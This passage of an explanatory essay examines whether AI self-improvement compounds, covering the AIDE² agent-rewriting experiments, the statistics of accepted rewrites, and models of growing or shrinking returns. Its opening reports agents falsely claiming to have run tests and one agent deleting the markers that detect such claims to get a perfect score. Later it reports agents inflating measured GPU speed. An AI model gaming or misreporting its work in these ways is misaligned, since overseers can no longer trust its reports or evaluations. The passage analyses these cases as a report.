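One agent also gamed its score, as EURISKO's heuristic had. The agents sometimes claimed to have run tests that they hadn't run, and the researchers asked for a version that wouldn't do this. The agent removed the markers that their software used to detect the false claims, so it got a perfect score without solving the problem.

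Even when no agent cheats, some useless changes will pass a test by chance. Srikanth and colleagues warn that accepting one such change can undermine all the later rounds, because they start from the wrong version.

AIDE² is a system that improves an agent that does AI research. The research agent works on tasks such as improving a program that trains a model, with a fixed budget for each. An outer agent reads the results and rewrites the research agent's code, and the system keeps the new version if it gets a higher average grade on private tests. In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that people had developed over two years got 0.749.

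The final agent also matched or beat the human-designed one on four benchmarks that had not been used to choose the rewrites. In one of these, the agents had to improve a physics-based weather forecasting program, which was unlike any task they had practised. The gain is fairly general, although every task involved improving code that a program could score. Part of the gain probably came from saving money. The original agent sent the language model a full history of its work each time, while the final one sent a short summary. This made typical prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, which left more of the budget for further attempts.

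The rewritten agents also cheated less, although the selection process had not rewarded this. On a separate set of GPU programming tasks, the share of cases in which an agent improved its measured speed without a matching improvement in real use fell from 55 to 32 per cent. The final agent also repaired a faulty scoring program instead of exploiting the fault.

### Whether the gains add up

Seven accepted rewrites look like steady accumulation, but a best-so-far record tends to rise even when nothing accumulates. Suppose that 100 agents get random grades from the same range. The second has a one in two chance of beating the first, the third has a one in three chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of times that someone sets a new record is

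1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The run that accepted seven rewrites was one of three. The others accepted two and four, so the average was 4.3. The number of accepted rewrites is therefore weak evidence that later rewrites built on earlier ones. The separate benchmarks are better evidence, because the final agent beat the original on all four, although the agent from round 47 beat the final one on two.

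For self-improvement to speed up, an improved agent should also be better at making improvements. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by replacing the human-designed outer agent used in the main run with the agent from round 47. They did three new runs of 50 rounds with the improved agent, and three runs with the human-designed one for comparison. The average final grade was 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-designed one. The average grade levelled off after about 20 rounds with the improved agent and about 40 with the human-designed one, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs each too few to decide the question. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that studies of research agents have not yet turned progress on research tasks into sustained growth in research ability.

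How far repeated self-improvement can go depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If the first gain is g and each later gain is r times the one before, the total after n rounds is

g + gr + gr² + … + grⁿ⁻¹ = g(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

When r is below 1, the total gain approaches g/(1 − r). The 27B model's best edit of itself gained 6.6 points. If r were 0.5, the total gain would stay below 13.2 points, a limit that corresponds to a rise from 57.2 to 70.4 per cent. The first three rounds would produce seven eighths of that gain. If r were 0.8, the limit would be 33 points. If r were 1, the model would reach 100 per cent in the seventh round.

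Nobody has measured r for weight edits. Fan and colleagues' edits replaced one another, so to measure r they would have to start a second round from the edited model and compare the average gain over several sessions in each round.

The 27B model's gains seem likely to shrink, because its best edits mainly helped it finish more answers. If it finished every answer and the extra ones were correct as often as the rest, it would score about 86 per cent. Finishing more answers could add at most about 29 points, and the best edit has already added nearly a quarter of that. To go further, the model would have to get more of its finished answers right.

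A percentage score would also make r fall as the model approached 100%, even if its ability kept growing at the same rate. An experimenter would need harder problems in later rounds, or a scale without a maximum, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Growing or shrinking returns

The classic argument for growing returns is that each improvement speeds up the search for the next. In 1996 Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and who run on those computers themselves. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The total time is

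2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 years

This is the same sum as before, but now the gains stay the same size and each takes less time than the last. Improvement is therefore unlimited within four years, unless the researchers reach a physical limit first.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) argues that an AI that used its gains to redesign itself would be changing the researcher as well as the speed of research, so the history of science might be a poor guide to its progress. The paper compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each split atom causes, on average, slightly more than one other to split, and dies out if it causes slightly fewer. A small difference in how many further improvements each improvement makes possible could likewise decide whether self-improvement takes off or stalls.

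The main argument for shrinking returns is that researchers find the easy improvements first. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and others calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Some steps also take a fixed time. In Yudkowsky's example, if building each new generation of computers took six months, the doublings could come at most twice a year. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider two similar limits on AI research: the computing power needed for experiments and the time needed to train new systems.

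Eth and Davidson treat the balance between these forces as a question about one number, here written ρ. It is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips, more efficient software means more research per day. Each doubling of the total effort then takes

2^(1 − ρ)

times as long as the one before. With ρ = 1.5, each takes 29 per cent less time than the last, so progress accelerates. With ρ = 0.5, each takes 41 per cent more time, so it slows down. Even then the AIs never stop improving. They just take longer and longer over each doubling.

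METR's estimate provides some recent evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used it to calculate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. A model's capabilities depend on both the computing power used in training and the methods that make use of it. If overall progress has doubled because of better methods alone, the methods must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

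pace of finding better methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling or tripling the pace of progress takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra thinks the figure may now be about ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. This estimate is very uncertain, but it roughly matches informal reports by Anthropic's staff. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, had earlier estimated a lower figure from the amount of code Anthropic produces, concluding that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output.

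Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very rapidly, even if ten times the labour yields only twice the progress, because the extra labour comes from AI and better AI can supply more of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent this. That is evidence for growing returns from AI research as a whole, in which many people and models work on data, training methods and software at once. It is only weak evidence about r for a model that edits its own weights.

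Such a model would avoid one of Eth and Davidson's limits, because it wouldn't have to wait for a successor to finish training. It might complete several rounds in a day, but speed alone wouldn't increase the total gain from those rounds. If r were 0.5, ten rounds would bring the 27B model's total gain to 13.2 points whether they took a day or a year.
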